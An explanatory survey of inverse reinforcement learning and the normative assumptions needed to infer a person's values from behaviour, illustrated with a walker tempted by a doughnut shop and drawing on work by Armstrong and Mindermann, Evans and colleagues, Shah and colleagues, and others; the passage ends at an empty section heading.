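# Normative assumptions for inferring human values from behaviour

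## Why behaviour alone does not settle what a person values

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer what a person wants from a record of what they do. The result is a reward function, a numerical statement of how good each outcome or action is for that person. Economists have pursued the same aim since the 1980s, calling it dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest application they know of fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, to learn how travellers weigh traffic against distance, hills, safety and scenery. Researchers who worry about how AI systems behave have a more ambitious use in mind. Nobody can write down in full what is good for people, but a system might be able to learn it by watching them. However, people make mistakes, and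 a record of behaviour does not show which parts of it are mistakes. Somebody has to supply an assumption about which parts are, called a normative assumption.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives an example of a woman who sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, which passes a doughnut shop. When she gets close to the shop, she goes in and eats there instead. The doughnut chain has another branch slightly nearer to where she started, so her walk was inefficient whether she wanted the café or the doughnut. She may have wanted the café and given in to temptation. She may also have wanted a doughnut after a stroll, or just a change that day. Anyone who means to help her has to choose between these explanations, because a good assistant would suggest a street that avoids the shop if she gave in to temptation, but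 would order the doughnut if that was what she wanted.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, considered the general problem of inferring what a person values when nobody knows how rational she is. They modelled the person as two parts: a reward function, R, which represents what she values, and a planner, p, which is the process, including its errors and biases, that turns R into behaviour. Together these produce her policy, π, which specifies what she would do in every situation, including situations that never arise. In symbols, p(R) = π. A planner and a reward function that together produce her policy form a planner-reward pair, which is one candidate explanation of her behaviour.

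Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows the whole policy, so the difficulty does not come from too little data. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano posed the same puzzle as the "easy goal inference problem", which is to find any reasonable approximation to what a human wants, given unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what that human would do after any sequence of observations. He described this easy version of the problem as wide open.

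In practice researchers choose a planner in advance. The traditional choice in economics is a perfect one: Kőszegi and Rabin, in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, describe the method of revealed preference as observing choices "under the maintained hypothesis of 100 percent rationality". A more forgiving choice is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality, in which a person chooses better options more often, with random errors:

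P(action) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

The value of an action includes what it brings now and what it can be expected to bring later. The number β, which is zero or more, measures how reliably the walker picks the better option. Suppose walking on to the café is worth 2 to her and going in for a doughnut is worth 1. With β = 0 she chooses at random, so she goes in 50 per cent of the time. With β = 1 she goes in about 27 per cent of the time, with β = 3 about 5 per cent, and as β grows without limit the share falls towards zero. Roboticists still use a parameter of this kind, and *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) either fixes it beforehand or estimates it along with the reward.

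The formula allows for random mistakes but not systematic ones. With two options and any β above zero, a person chooses the better option more than half the time. So if the walker ends up with a doughnut four evenings out of five, the formula implies that the doughnut is worth more to her. Evans and colleagues give a more serious example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit, and regrets each cigarette. A model can predict this person's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what they value.

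As Rawat and Rust explain, economists derive the formula by assuming a person who makes no errors. Each evening she has passing tastes that the observer cannot see, and she picks the best option given those tastes. Other researchers interpret the variation in her choices as failure to optimise. For a single choice at the shop door, the two accounts give exactly the same probabilities, so her behaviour there is consistent with both.

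### Explanations that fit and make no sense

Some of the ambiguity would remain even if people were perfectly rational. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) mentions the simplest case, a reward of zero for everything. No action is then better than any other, so whatever the walker did was optimal. Rawat and Rust give a subtler case. If the reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that she takes it, the noisy-rationality formula with β = 1 reproduces her probabilities exactly, but the observer learns nothing new about her. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Choices, situations, and happiness*, argue that even endless records of perfectly rational choices would not show which circumstances are good for the people who made them.

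Some technical ambiguity about a person's reward function is harmless, and some can be reduced. Doubling every reward is harmless because it leaves the ranking of outcomes unchanged. Rawat and Rust also cite a proof that observing the same person in two sufficiently different environments makes her reward function identifiable, meaning that the data determine it uniquely or nearly so (here, up to a constant). But the proof assumes that the observer knows how she plans.

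If we don't know how a person's planner turns her reward function into a policy, her behaviour can't rule out any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. They also use a result from earlier work on corrupted reward signals to bound how much reward a system acting on her behalf could lose compared with acting optimally. Whatever the system does, there is a reward function consistent with her behaviour under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible conduct could lose.

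Some of the pairs that fit are absurd as accounts of a person, and these are called degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three of them, and all three fit the walker perfectly:

- **The indifferent planner with zero reward.** She values nothing. Her planner produces the same movements whatever reward function it receives, so she heads for the café and veers into the doughnut shop much as a leaf goes down a gutter. An assistant that believed this would see no reason to do anything for her.
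- **The greedy planner with a reward for whatever she did.** Every action she takes is worth 1 at the moment she takes it and every alternative is worth 0. Her planner grabs the largest immediate reward. Setting out for the café was what she wanted at the front door, turning aside was what she wanted outside the shop, and she has never made a mistake in her life.
- **The anti-greedy planner with the negative of that reward.** Every action she takes is worth −1 and every alternative 0, and her planner reliably picks the worst thing on offer. She hated setting out, and she hated the doughnut. An assistant that believed this would try to make her do anything except what she does.

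These three could easily be ruled out by hand, but a sensible pair has a twin that is harder to exclude. Suppose that, on the sensible account, the walker values the café meal at 2 and the doughnut at 1, and her planner pursues what she values until something sweet comes within reach. In the twin, the café meal is worth −2 and the doughnut −1, and the planner pursues the opposite of what she values. The two minus signs cancel, so the twin predicts the same walk and keeps all the psychological detail of the sensible account, but it reverses every preference. On this account, she heads for the café because she pursues what she dislikes, until a lapse takes her into the doughnut shop, which she minds less.

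Inspecting the mechanism behind behaviour does not necessarily help. The online essay *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes a device whose entire program is to press one button until an outsider flips a switch, then press a different button until the outsider flips it back. The device might value the first button, in which case the switch coerces it. It might value the second, in which case the switch frees it. Or the switch might change what it likes. The smell of frying dough could affect the walker in any of these ways. One reader objected that such a device has no more values than a retractable pen. That seems right about the device, but the essay's author replied that many human values, mainly the ones people have examined least, also change with considerations of doubtful relevance. Christiano similarly worries that, even with a mature science of the mind, the answer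 to what a person is really after might be "Your question wasn't well defined."

### Why the tie matters

Scientists are mostly untroubled when two theories make the same predictions. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, another online essay, imagines a rival to general relativity in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly where Einstein's equations would send it. No observation will ever favour one theory over the other, but this does not matter, because an engineer can use whichever is more convenient. Choosing between preferences that fit the same behaviour matters a great deal, because a system may go on to maximise the one it settles on. A comment under the essay gives a pair of cases. A person drinks coffee every morning, and an AI system infers that she would rather not and that drinking it is a mistake. She also does not take heroin, but if she tried it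 she would behave like someone who wants it, so the system could equally infer that her abstinence is the mistake. Both inferences fit what she does now, and they differ only in what the observer treats as irrational.

This is why Christiano writes that the model of human error "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair". With a perfectly accurate model of the walker, a machine can only imitate her. To serve her interests better than she does herself, it also needs a way to identify which parts of her behaviour to disregard, and predictive accuracy does not provide one.

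Preferring the simpler explanation, the usual way to break a tie, does not single out the sensible pair. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that, given the policy, a degenerate pair takes only a few more lines of code, whereas a sensible pair has to specify a great many biases in detail. The sign-flipped twin differs from the sensible pair by two minus signs, so those two are about equally simple.

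Armstrong has since put the argument more briefly, in terms of information. A person's biases and preferences together contain more information than her behaviour, or even her full policy. Her planner and reward function determine everything she would do, but they can't be computed from it because many pairs produce the same policy. Choosing one pair therefore adds information. The paper illustrates how much with an experiment on anchoring, the pull that an irrelevant number exerts on a judgment. The last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods. A sensible pair has to specify how strong this effect is for chocolate and for wine (it seems stronger for chocolate) in this person, not just in the average shopper, and then do the same for every other bias.

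One can fairly object that extra information does not prove the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, because every explanation goes beyond what it explains. The laws of physics and a starting state also contain more than the list of events that follows from them, and physicists still use them successfully. Armstrong and Mindermann offer the claim about complexity as a conjecture. But the objection does not rule out the twin, because if the sensible pair turns out to be surprisingly short, its negative will be too.

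### What a normative assumption does

The missing information has to come from a normative assumption, which favours one planner-reward pair over another when both predict the same behaviour. A crude one for the walker would be that what people set out to do reflects their values better than what they do when they can smell frying food. People must already hold many such assumptions, since they frequently judge one another's mistakes and often agree.

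A normative assumption can take two forms, a changed prior or an extra update. Suppose one account of the walker says that she wanted the café and gave in, another says that she wanted a doughnut after a stroll, and each comes with a planner that yields her exact policy. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each account by how well it predicted what she did. Both predicted it equally well, so if the odds between them start even, they stay even however long anyone watches her. With a changed prior, the odds start at 9 to 1 in favour of the café. With an extra update, they start even and, whenever she abandons a planned meal for something fried, shift by an amount that Bayes' rule does not call for, until they reach 9 to 1. In both cases, we assume the 9 to 1 odds rather than measure them. The two forms are equivalent, so the choice between them depends on which is easier to compute in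 a given case.

Armstrong concludes from this that a normative assumption is part of the definition of a person's reward, rather than a tool for estimating a reward that already exists. Someone who doubts a thermometer can check it against another one, but someone who doubts the assumption about fryers can compare it only with more behaviour, which both accounts predicted, and with other normative assumptions. Observation therefore cannot confirm it, though people can judge whether the resulting reward function is a good account of the person. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of Hume's point that we cannot conclude how things ought to be from a description of how they are without some further premise.

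A philosopher who thinks there is a fact about what is good for the walker, independent of anyone's assumptions, will prefer to call the assumption a fallible guide to that fact rather than a definition. In practice this changes nothing, because watching her cannot show that the guide is reliable. Economists have reached a similar view. Rawat and Rust conclude that there is no unique answer without strong prior assumptions about rewards and beliefs, that such assumptions are hard to verify, and that relatively little work exists on inferring the rewards of people who are not fully rational.

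The assumptions on offer range from lists of known biases to readings of brain activity. Four questions allow a comparison between them:

1. Which rival pairs does the assumption rule out?
2. Which does it leave standing?
3. Where does it fail?
4. Whose judgment does it rely on?

Noisy rationality is itself a normative assumption. It rules out the anti-greedy planner and the sign-flipped twin, because β cannot be negative. It also rules out the zero reward for anyone whose choices show a pattern, because a person who valued everything equally would choose at random. It does not rule out the reward for whatever she did, in the graded form of Rawat and Rust's logarithm. The assumption fails when a person keeps repeating the same lapse, as the smoker does. It also relies on the modeller's judgment that people depart from what is best for them only by accident.

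## Assuming a short list of biases

One way to improve on noisy rationality is to assume that a person pursues what she values rationally, except for a few recurring defects that psychologists have already described. The observer then infers the strength of each defect along with the reward function. Evans and colleagues began this approach in the paper that introduced the walker and the doughnut shop. They assumed that a person may have false beliefs about her surroundings and a present bias, which is an excessive preference for whatever she can have right now.

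### Temptation and ignorance

The paper models present bias as hyperbolic discounting. A reward that lies d steps in the future counts for only

1 / (1 + k × d)

of its full worth, where k is the strength of the bias. If k is 1 per day, $100 today beats $110 tomorrow, which counts for only $55. Move both offers a month away and the order flips: $100 after 30 days counts for $3.23, and $110 after 31 days for $3.44. When the thirtieth day arrives, the person wants the $100 after all. Exponential discounting, which takes off the same fraction for every step of delay, never produces such a reversal, and Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, point to an old proof that it is the only kind of discounting that never does.

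Suppose the café meal is worth 2 to the walker, a doughnut is worth 1, and k is 1 per minute. The doughnut shop on her route is 9 minutes away and the café is 12. At her front door, the doughnut counts for 1/10, or 0.10, and the café meal for 2/13, or about 0.15, so she sets out for the café. At the shop door, the doughnut counts for its full 1, while the café meal, three minutes further on, counts for 2/4, or 0.5. She goes into the shop, although neither meal's worth to her has changed since she left home.

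Evans and colleagues distinguish two kinds of person with this bias. A naive person plans as though she will weigh her options later as she does now, so she is surprised when she buys the doughnut. A sophisticated person foresees the lapse and plans around it. Suppose a detour that avoids the shop takes 14 minutes, so the café counts for about 0.13 at the front door. The chain's nearer branch is 8 minutes away and counts for 0.11. The sophisticated walker takes the detour. If roadworks close it, she goes to the nearer branch, because she knows she would buy a doughnut on the short route anyway. To an observer, this looks like a simple love of doughnuts. She would trust herself to walk past the shop only if the café were worth more than 4.

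The second defect is false belief. The person assigns a probability to each relevant fact, such as whether a shop is open, updates it when she sees evidence, and plans accordingly. A doughnut lover might walk past the turning for the nearer branch because she wrongly thinks it has closed.

To infer anything from a walk, the method runs this planner forwards for every combination of reward function, beliefs, strength of bias, kind of person (unbiased, naive or sophisticated) and amount of random noise. Each combination makes the observed steps more or less probable, and Bayes' rule does the rest:

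P(combination | steps) ∝ P(steps | combination) × P(combination)

Using this method, an observer would infer from the walker's route that she either moves very erratically or is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than a doughnut, because she set out for it, but not by enough to resist the doughnut. With the distances and bias above, the café is worth between about 1.4 and 4 doughnuts to her. So allowing for a bias does not make the reward function arbitrary, provided the observer knows what form the bias takes.

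### Comparison with human onlookers

Evans and colleagues asked people to interpret the same walks. In the first experiment, 120 people learned that the walker knew the neighbourhood and saw two earlier outings that suggested she preferred the café. They rated several explanations, scoring temptation highest for the walk that ended in the doughnut shop and avoiding temptation highest for the detour. In the second experiment, people saw no earlier outings and were not told that the walker knew which shops were open. Thirty-one of them wrote explanations of the doughnut walk and 40 of the detour. False beliefs and plain preferences ranked above temptation. The model's ordering was similar, with the same top three explanations in each case. Temptation scored lower in the model because that explanation works only for a narrow range of values.

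The third experiment compared the method with simple counting. Fifty people saw three outings, two of which ended at the doughnut shop and one at the café. The model gave a 59 per cent probability that the walker preferred the café, whereas a version without present bias inferred that she preferred doughnuts. Of the participants, 54 per cent chose the café, with a margin of error of 7 points either way, so the result is compatible with an even split. It is still some evidence that onlookers don't simply count visits, which would have favoured the doughnut shop by two to one.

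All three experiments measure how well the inferred preferences agree with onlookers' judgments. None checks them against the walker's own account, because the walker is only a figure on a grid. Evans and colleagues assume that people read each other's preferences well in simple, familiar settings, and they list finding a different standard of comparison as a priority for later work.

### How much the list contributes

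A smaller calculation shows where the conclusion about the walker comes from. The likelihoods below are invented. Each is the probability that a person who fits the account would walk past the turning for the nearer branch, head towards the café and end up in the farther doughnut shop. Every account on the list starts with equal probability, and the last three columns give its probability after the walk.

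| Account of the walker | Likelihood | No biases allowed | Present bias allowed | Self-defeating planner added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased, prefers doughnuts | 0.05 | 71% | 6% | 4% |
| Unbiased, prefers the café | 0.02 | 29% | 3% | 1% |
| Present-biased, prefers the café | 0.60 | – | 78% | 44% |
| Present-biased, prefers doughnuts | 0.10 | – | 13% | 7% |
| Self-defeating, prefers doughnuts | 0.60 | – | – | 44% |
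| **Total for the café** | | **29%** | **81%** | **45%** |

If the observer allows no biases, the walker probably prefers doughnuts. If the list includes present bias, she probably prefers the café, with a probability of about 81 per cent. The second-to-last row adds the hypothesis that she prefers doughnuts but her planner works against her aims. This hypothesis reverses both the preferences and the planner of the tempted café lover, so it predicts exactly the same walk and receives the same probability. The probability that she prefers the café then falls to about 45 per cent.

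The walk is the same in every column. If the walker does the same thing on a second evening, the café's probability rises to 97 per cent when the twin is off the list, but only to 49 per cent when the twin is on it.

A self-defeating planner should arguably get much less than an equal share of the weight. If it gets a hundredth of the weight of each other account, the café's probability returns to 80 per cent after one walk. That seems sensible, but the choice of a hundredth is a judgment about people in general that we could not have learned from any walk. A short list gives the twin, and the greedy and anti-greedy planners, a weight of zero by leaving them out.

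### Newer lists

Most later work takes the same approach but assumes a different bias. The closest successor with human data is *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), which uses two simulated road tasks, with 52 people crossing a street and 47 overtaking on a highway. The assumed bias is short foresight, meaning that a person adds up rewards only a certain number of steps ahead, uses a rough estimate for everything beyond, and looks further ahead in some situations than in others. The method learns one reward function shared by several planners that differ in how far they look, and then fits how much weight each planner gets in each situation.

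On rounds held back from training, the method predicted the next move correctly 65 per cent of the time in the street task and 72 per cent in the highway task. A standard method that assumes unlimited foresight scored 55 and 63 per cent. The two methods inferred similar rewards, which correlated at about 0.75 and 0.86, not much below the correlation between two training runs of the same method. The gain therefore seems to come mainly from a better model of how people plan rather than of what they want. A program that imitated the participants without inferring any reward scored higher than both methods, at 69 and 79 per cent, so predictive accuracy is weak evidence that the reward function is right.

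Kim and colleagues also looked for outside evidence about the defect by comparing the foresight they inferred with questionnaire answers. More anxious pedestrians varied less in how far they looked ahead, with a correlation of about −0.3, but the correlation weakened and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for how well people had scored.

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models inattention in drivers. The driver forms a simplified picture of the road and then drives perfectly for that picture. Whether the picture includes an object depends on how much the object matters for the plan, a small penalty for each object included, and the driver's habits. Someone who learned to drive in southern California, for instance, may overlook ice. The method takes the reward as known (100 for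 reaching the goal, −10 for hitting a cone, −100 for hitting a parked car) and infers only the strength of the habits.

In a test on 1,000 simulated drivers with 125 drives each, the method recovered their habits about ice and cones well and those about parked cars less well. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that a driver will usually attend to one whatever her habits, so her behaviour reveals little about them. A second test placed 215 simulated drivers in scenes from real traffic recordings, where about 12 minutes of driving from each was enough to recover a different set of habits. But the same model was used to generate the drives and to interpret them. Banerjee and colleagues say that they still need to validate the method on human behaviour, and that inferring rewards and attention together is future work.

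Some mistakes go away with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers a person who is still finding out what she likes, such as someone who tries several film genres before settling on thrillers. The paper is purely mathematical, and its results differ for two kinds of learner.

The first kind merely gets better at choosing, in that her lost reward, averaged over all her choices so far, shrinks towards zero. An observer can then work out her best option by assuming it is her latest choice, but in general can learn nothing about the other options. The proof uses a person who always orders the same dish. She may like only that dish or like every dish equally, and an observer can never tell which from her orders.

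The second kind follows noisy rationality throughout, and her estimates of the rewards converge on the truth. The observer can recover her whole reward function, up to a constant, from how often she chooses each option. With β = 1, someone who orders noodles 60 per cent of the time, curry 30 per cent and soup 10 per cent values noodles 0.69 more than curry (the logarithm of 60/30) and curry 1.10 more than soup. This is possible because she keeps making errors, which show how she ranks the options she likes less. But the observer must assume that, apart from noise, the habits she settles into reflect what she values. That may be reasonable for film genres, but with the smoker who wishes to quit, the observer would mistake the habit for a preference.

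In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2026) specify the form of people's shortcuts and learn the shortcuts themselves from data. In their model, a person comparing two options first simplifies each feature by her own rule, such as ignoring it or noting only whether it passes a threshold. She then combines the results into a choice. They derive this two-stage form from a few axioms, including that the order of presentation makes no difference. Their data come from two studies, with 15 and 40 participants, who decided which of two patients should receive a kidney.

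The models predicted about 90 per cent of held-back choices in both studies. Ordinary logistic regression, which gives each feature a fixed weight, predicted 90 and 89 per cent, so the models' advantage is that they describe how each person decides. For example, one participant treated any number of dependents above zero as roughly the same, mostly ignored past crimes, and considered the years of life a transplant would add only when a patient had no dependents.

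These rules may not be defects. Counting three dependents like one could be a way to save effort or a considered view that large families should not get priority. An earlier version of the paper, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), suggests using the method to find biased rules and replace them with better ones that the user specifies, so the user has to decide which rules are biased. The axioms also reflect a judgement about how people should decide. Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that the axioms describe an "ideal" process and that people sometimes violate them, and they ask whether a system built on the axioms would match how people decide or an idealised version of it.

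### Biases missing from the list

When a person has a bias that the list omits, the method has to attribute its effects to something else, often the reward function. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that a learned reward can reflect beliefs and constraints that the model leaves out. For example, a commuter who avoids a bridge because she wrongly thinks it is closed, or because she cannot get a pushchair up its steps, will seem to dislike the bridge.

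Banerjee and colleagues deliberately constructed an example by simulating a driver who tends to overlook ice, then applying a standard method that assumes full attention to her drives. The method could adjust her noise and discounting, and could infer that she liked ice between traffic cones, but it still fitted badly. The reconstructed driver was more erratic than the original and sometimes failed to reach the goal. She also crossed mainly the first of two ice patches, while the original crossed both about equally often.

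In that case, the poor fit revealed the omission. But a rich enough reward function can often reproduce the behaviour caused by a missing bias, so an observer can't rely on a poor fit to reveal it. Suppose the walker turns left at a certain corner every evening purely from habit, and the list contains only false beliefs and present bias. A small reward for being in that street reproduces her behaviour perfectly, and an assistant that trusts this inferred reward will keep sending her down a street she doesn't care about.

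Adding habit to the list would fix this case, but every addition gives each reward function another way to fit the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that if the list includes every possible planner, any reward function fits. A short list may therefore lead to a definite but wrong answer, while a long one may barely narrow down the reward function. The modeller has to decide where to stop, usually guided by which biases psychologists have studied and named so far. The alternative is to learn the planner from data without a list.

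### When a bias and a taste fit equally well

Even with a complete list of biases, more than one explanation can fit the same behaviour. The sophisticated walker's detour seems to be good evidence of present bias, since she accepts a longer walk to avoid the doughnut shop, but she might also enjoy the longer street. An observer could test this by watching her on a day when the shop is closed. If she then takes the short route, a taste for the longer street doesn't explain the detour, but she may dislike the smell of frying. Each test of this kind can rule out a particular taste, but a different one could still explain what she does.

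Skalse and Abate show that the difficulty remains even when the observer has unlimited data and knows the exact form and strength of the bias. In their example, a woman can join a gym or go home, and if she joins, she can then exercise or go home. Joining is worth −1 to her, exercising −16, and the benefits that follow 30. With k = 1, she values joining and then exercising at −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at the start, so she joins. Once she is a member, she values exercising at −16 + 15 = −1, so she goes home.

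A woman with very different preferences would behave identically. For her, joining is worth 1, exercising is worth −1, and no benefits follow. Under the same naive planner, joining is still 1 better than going home and exercising is still 1 worse, so even with noise in her choices, every probability is the same. The first woman would gain 13 in total if someone got her to exercise, while the second likes being a member and has no reason to exercise.

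Offering these two a binding agreement to exercise tomorrow would distinguish them, because the first would sign and the second would refuse. But the theorem also covers the situation with the agreement added, so a different ambiguity remains. In nearly every environment with a fixed end, and for nearly every rate of exponential discounting, any reward function has an alternative that produces the same biased behaviour but would lead someone free of the bias to act differently.

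The discounting also may not be a defect. The first woman wants to exercise when she is outside the gym but not when she is inside it, and Skalse and Abate point out that there is more than one way to define the best policy for such a person. Evans and colleagues judge the walker's preferences by what each meal is worth before any discount, which places all of the discount in her planner. Someone who thinks she cares more about the next minute than about the next quarter of an hour would place it in her reward function. Both models predict the same walk, including the doughnut, and the modeller chooses between them before the inference begins.

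## Learning an unknown way of deciding

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the whole planner from data instead of starting with a list of biases. They give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. An observer who knows only about present bias might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and a system acting on that conclusion might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

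Learning the planner still requires assumptions, because any reward function is consistent with any behaviour under some planner. Shah and colleagues make assumptions about planners in general instead of about particular biases.

### Assumptions in place of a list

They assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, though she may want different things in each, and they favour simple planners over complicated ones. They also assume either that she is close to optimal or that the observer already knows her reward function in some of the tasks. The table shows the effect on each degenerate pair.

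| Degenerate account of the person | One simple planner for all tasks | Same, and close to optimal | Same, and some rewards known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values nothing, and her planner ignores rewards | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Values whatever she did | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Always picks the worst option | Remains | Removed | Removed |
| Sign-flipped twin | Remains | Removed | Removed |

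Suppose the walker heads for the café on Monday and for the library on Tuesday, through the same streets. A planner that ignores rewards would produce the same route on both days, so she cannot be using it for both. The other degenerate pairs still fit her behaviour, because each applies one simple rule to every task and changes the reward function to suit the task.

Assuming that she is close to optimal rules out planners that work against her. Knowing her rewards also rules them out, since an observer who knows that she wants to reach the library can see that she walks towards it. But neither assumption rules out a reward function that rewards whatever she did, because a perfect planner with that function would do exactly what she did. In their experiments, Shah and colleagues excluded the simplest form of this reward function by letting rewards depend only on where a person is, not on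 what she does there.

This approach needs a source for the known rewards. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, point out that experimenters who ask people for their reward functions must already have a view about which biases distort the answers. If that view is wrong, the experimenters will be wrong about what people want, and the data will not correct them. Assuming that a person is near-optimal removes the need to know what she wanted in any particular task, but it relies on a judgment that she is generally competent.

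### Training a planner

The planner that Shah and colleagues train is a value iteration network, a kind of neural network. It takes a map and a reward for each square, and returns the probability of each move. It passes value from each square to its neighbours ten times, so that a distant reward raises the value of the squares that lead to it. Exact planning does similar arithmetic with fixed rules, but the network's rules depend on adjustable numbers. The predicted moves change smoothly with these numbers and with the rewards, so a computer can adjust either step by step until the predictions match what the person did.

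When the rewards for some tasks are known, the computer first holds them fixed and adjusts the network. It then holds the network fixed and adjusts the rewards for the remaining tasks. When no rewards are known, it first trains the network to imitate a simulated perfect planner, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

Shah and colleagues tested both methods on simulated people in random 14-by-14 grids, where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some of them planned perfectly. Others had a naive or sophisticated present bias, looked only a few steps ahead, or underestimated or overestimated their chance of slipping sideways. Each kind came with and without random noise, making twelve in all. A method's score was the true reward a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred rewards, as a share of the maximum possible.

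All the methods used the same network. Assuming a perfect planner scored 67 per cent on average, and assuming noisy rationality scored 80 per cent. Learning the planner from known rewards scored about 90 per cent. Learning the planner and reward jointly scored 86 per cent from a near-optimal start, but under 3 per cent without one. Yet joint training without that start predicted behaviour best. For simulated people who planned perfectly, it correctly predicted 72 per cent of moves in new grids, against 64 per cent with the near-optimal start. A sensible planner and reward fit the moves no better than the same pair with both signs flipped, so the method's normative assumption lies in its starting point, which is all that favours the sensible pair.

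The network was also a poor substitute for exact planning. Replacing it with an exact procedure raised the score for simulated people who planned perfectly from between 86 and 89 per cent to 98 per cent. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the planner, but their results support this only for people without random noise. For the biased kinds without noise, an exact planner that made no allowance for bias scored between 88 and 99 per cent, and the learned planners scored between 81 and 92. With noise, the exact planner scored as low as 9 per cent, and its average over all twelve kinds was 72, well below both learning methods.

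No real people took part. Shah and colleagues also call the shared planner a strong assumption, since people probably use different shortcuts for different kinds of task. For example, someone may plan her route to work well but plan her savings badly.

### What makes a reward function identifiable

Economists have worked out how much information about a person's rewards is missing from her choices, even when they know the planner. Rawat and Rust count one missing number in every situation. If she has five options, for example, the observer has five rewards to find, but her choice probabilities contain only four independent numbers because they must add up to one.

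A common remedy is to assume a value for the reward of one option in each situation. Lee and colleagues (2026), whose work Rawat and Rust describe, studied readers of serial fiction. These readers can always stop reading, and the researchers set the reward for stopping at zero. If an assumption like this is wrong, the model still fits the behaviour perfectly, but the inferred rewards are wrong and predictions about new circumstances may be too.

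When rewards are known, behaviour can also reveal part of the planner. Anderson and colleagues (2025) studied professional tennis servers, assuming that winning the game is worth 1 and losing it 0. They used the direction of each serve to infer how the server believes direction affects the chance of winning. This resembles the known-rewards method of Shah and colleagues, applied to real people. It works because everyone agrees on what a server is trying to do, and because the economists assume the rest of the planner and restrict the form of the beliefs.

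Watching a person in more than one environment helps in a different way, by distinguishing reward functions that produce the same behaviour in one of them. Suppose turning left at the bank leads the walker into a park. One reward function gives her a bonus of 10 for that turn and a penalty of 10 for leaving the park, and another includes neither. If she never ends a walk in the park, the bonus and the penalty always cancel (ignoring discounting), so her behaviour is the same under both. Now suppose roadworks divert the left turn away from the park. She would then circle the block to collect the bonus repeatedly under the first reward function but not under the second.

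Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved that two environments can be enough to identify the reward. Their proof assumes a planner that maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping choices varied, as Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Varied environments identify the reward only once we assume the form of the planner. Without that assumption, the sign-flipped twin predicts the walker's behaviour after the roadworks exactly as well as the sensible account does, and would do so in any number of towns.

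### Setting a limit on lost reward

It is possible to assume much less about the planner. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, ask only for an upper limit, ε, on how much reward each demonstrator loses by acting imperfectly. They then keep every reward function that satisfies

best achievable reward − reward the demonstrator obtains ≤ ε

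for all the demonstrators at once. What remains is called the feasible reward set, and each new demonstrator can only shrink it or leave it unchanged.

Suppose a walker ends up with a doughnut four evenings out of five, and rewards are scaled so that the two meals' values add up to 1. If the café is better by some amount g, she loses 0.8 × g on average, so a limit of 0.1 on this loss allows the café to be better by at most 0.125. If the doughnut is better by g, she loses only 0.2 × g, so the doughnut may be better by up to 0.5. The set therefore includes reward functions that favour either meal. With a limit of 0.5, the café could be better by as much as 0.625. A strict limit thus excludes any account on which she mostly acts against a strong preference, including most sign-flipped twins, while a lenient limit allows them.

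Kim and colleagues prove that the set can narrow towards the reward functions that make the best behaviour optimal, even if nobody demonstrates that behaviour. This happens if some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to the best behaviour and their limits are small. It can also happen when every demonstrator is poor, provided that for each wrong reward function, some demonstrator's loss is almost exactly the declared limit under a correct reward function and above it under the wrong one. In both cases the limits must be high enough not to exclude the true reward function.

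They tested the idea on a simulated grid with 20 shortcut portals, where each demonstrator knew about only one portal. Under the inferred rewards, the truly best behaviour fell short of optimal by 0.389 with one demonstrator and by 0.043 with 20. A noisy-rationality method barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550, because it gives high reward to whatever the demonstrators did often, and none of them performed well. A test with a small language model and five arithmetic tools gave a similar pattern. Each simulated demonstrator could use only one tool correctly, and the inferred reward was higher for the correct answer than for a nearly correct one 64 per cent of the time with one demonstrator and 75 per cent with all five.

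These demonstrators are programs that share one aim and differ only in what they know. The method looks for a single reward function behind all of them, so it would not fit people who want different things. A reward function that values everything equally also stays in the set, because no demonstrator can lose reward under it. To choose a more useful one, Kim and colleagues pick the reward function that best separates the demonstrators from some baseline behaviour assumed to be worse. When nobody knows the limits, they suggest starting with lenient ones and tightening them gradually. But a limit on lost reward is a claim about how well a person serves her own values. Her behaviour does not show this, so somebody has to judge her competence first.

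### How wrong the planner can be

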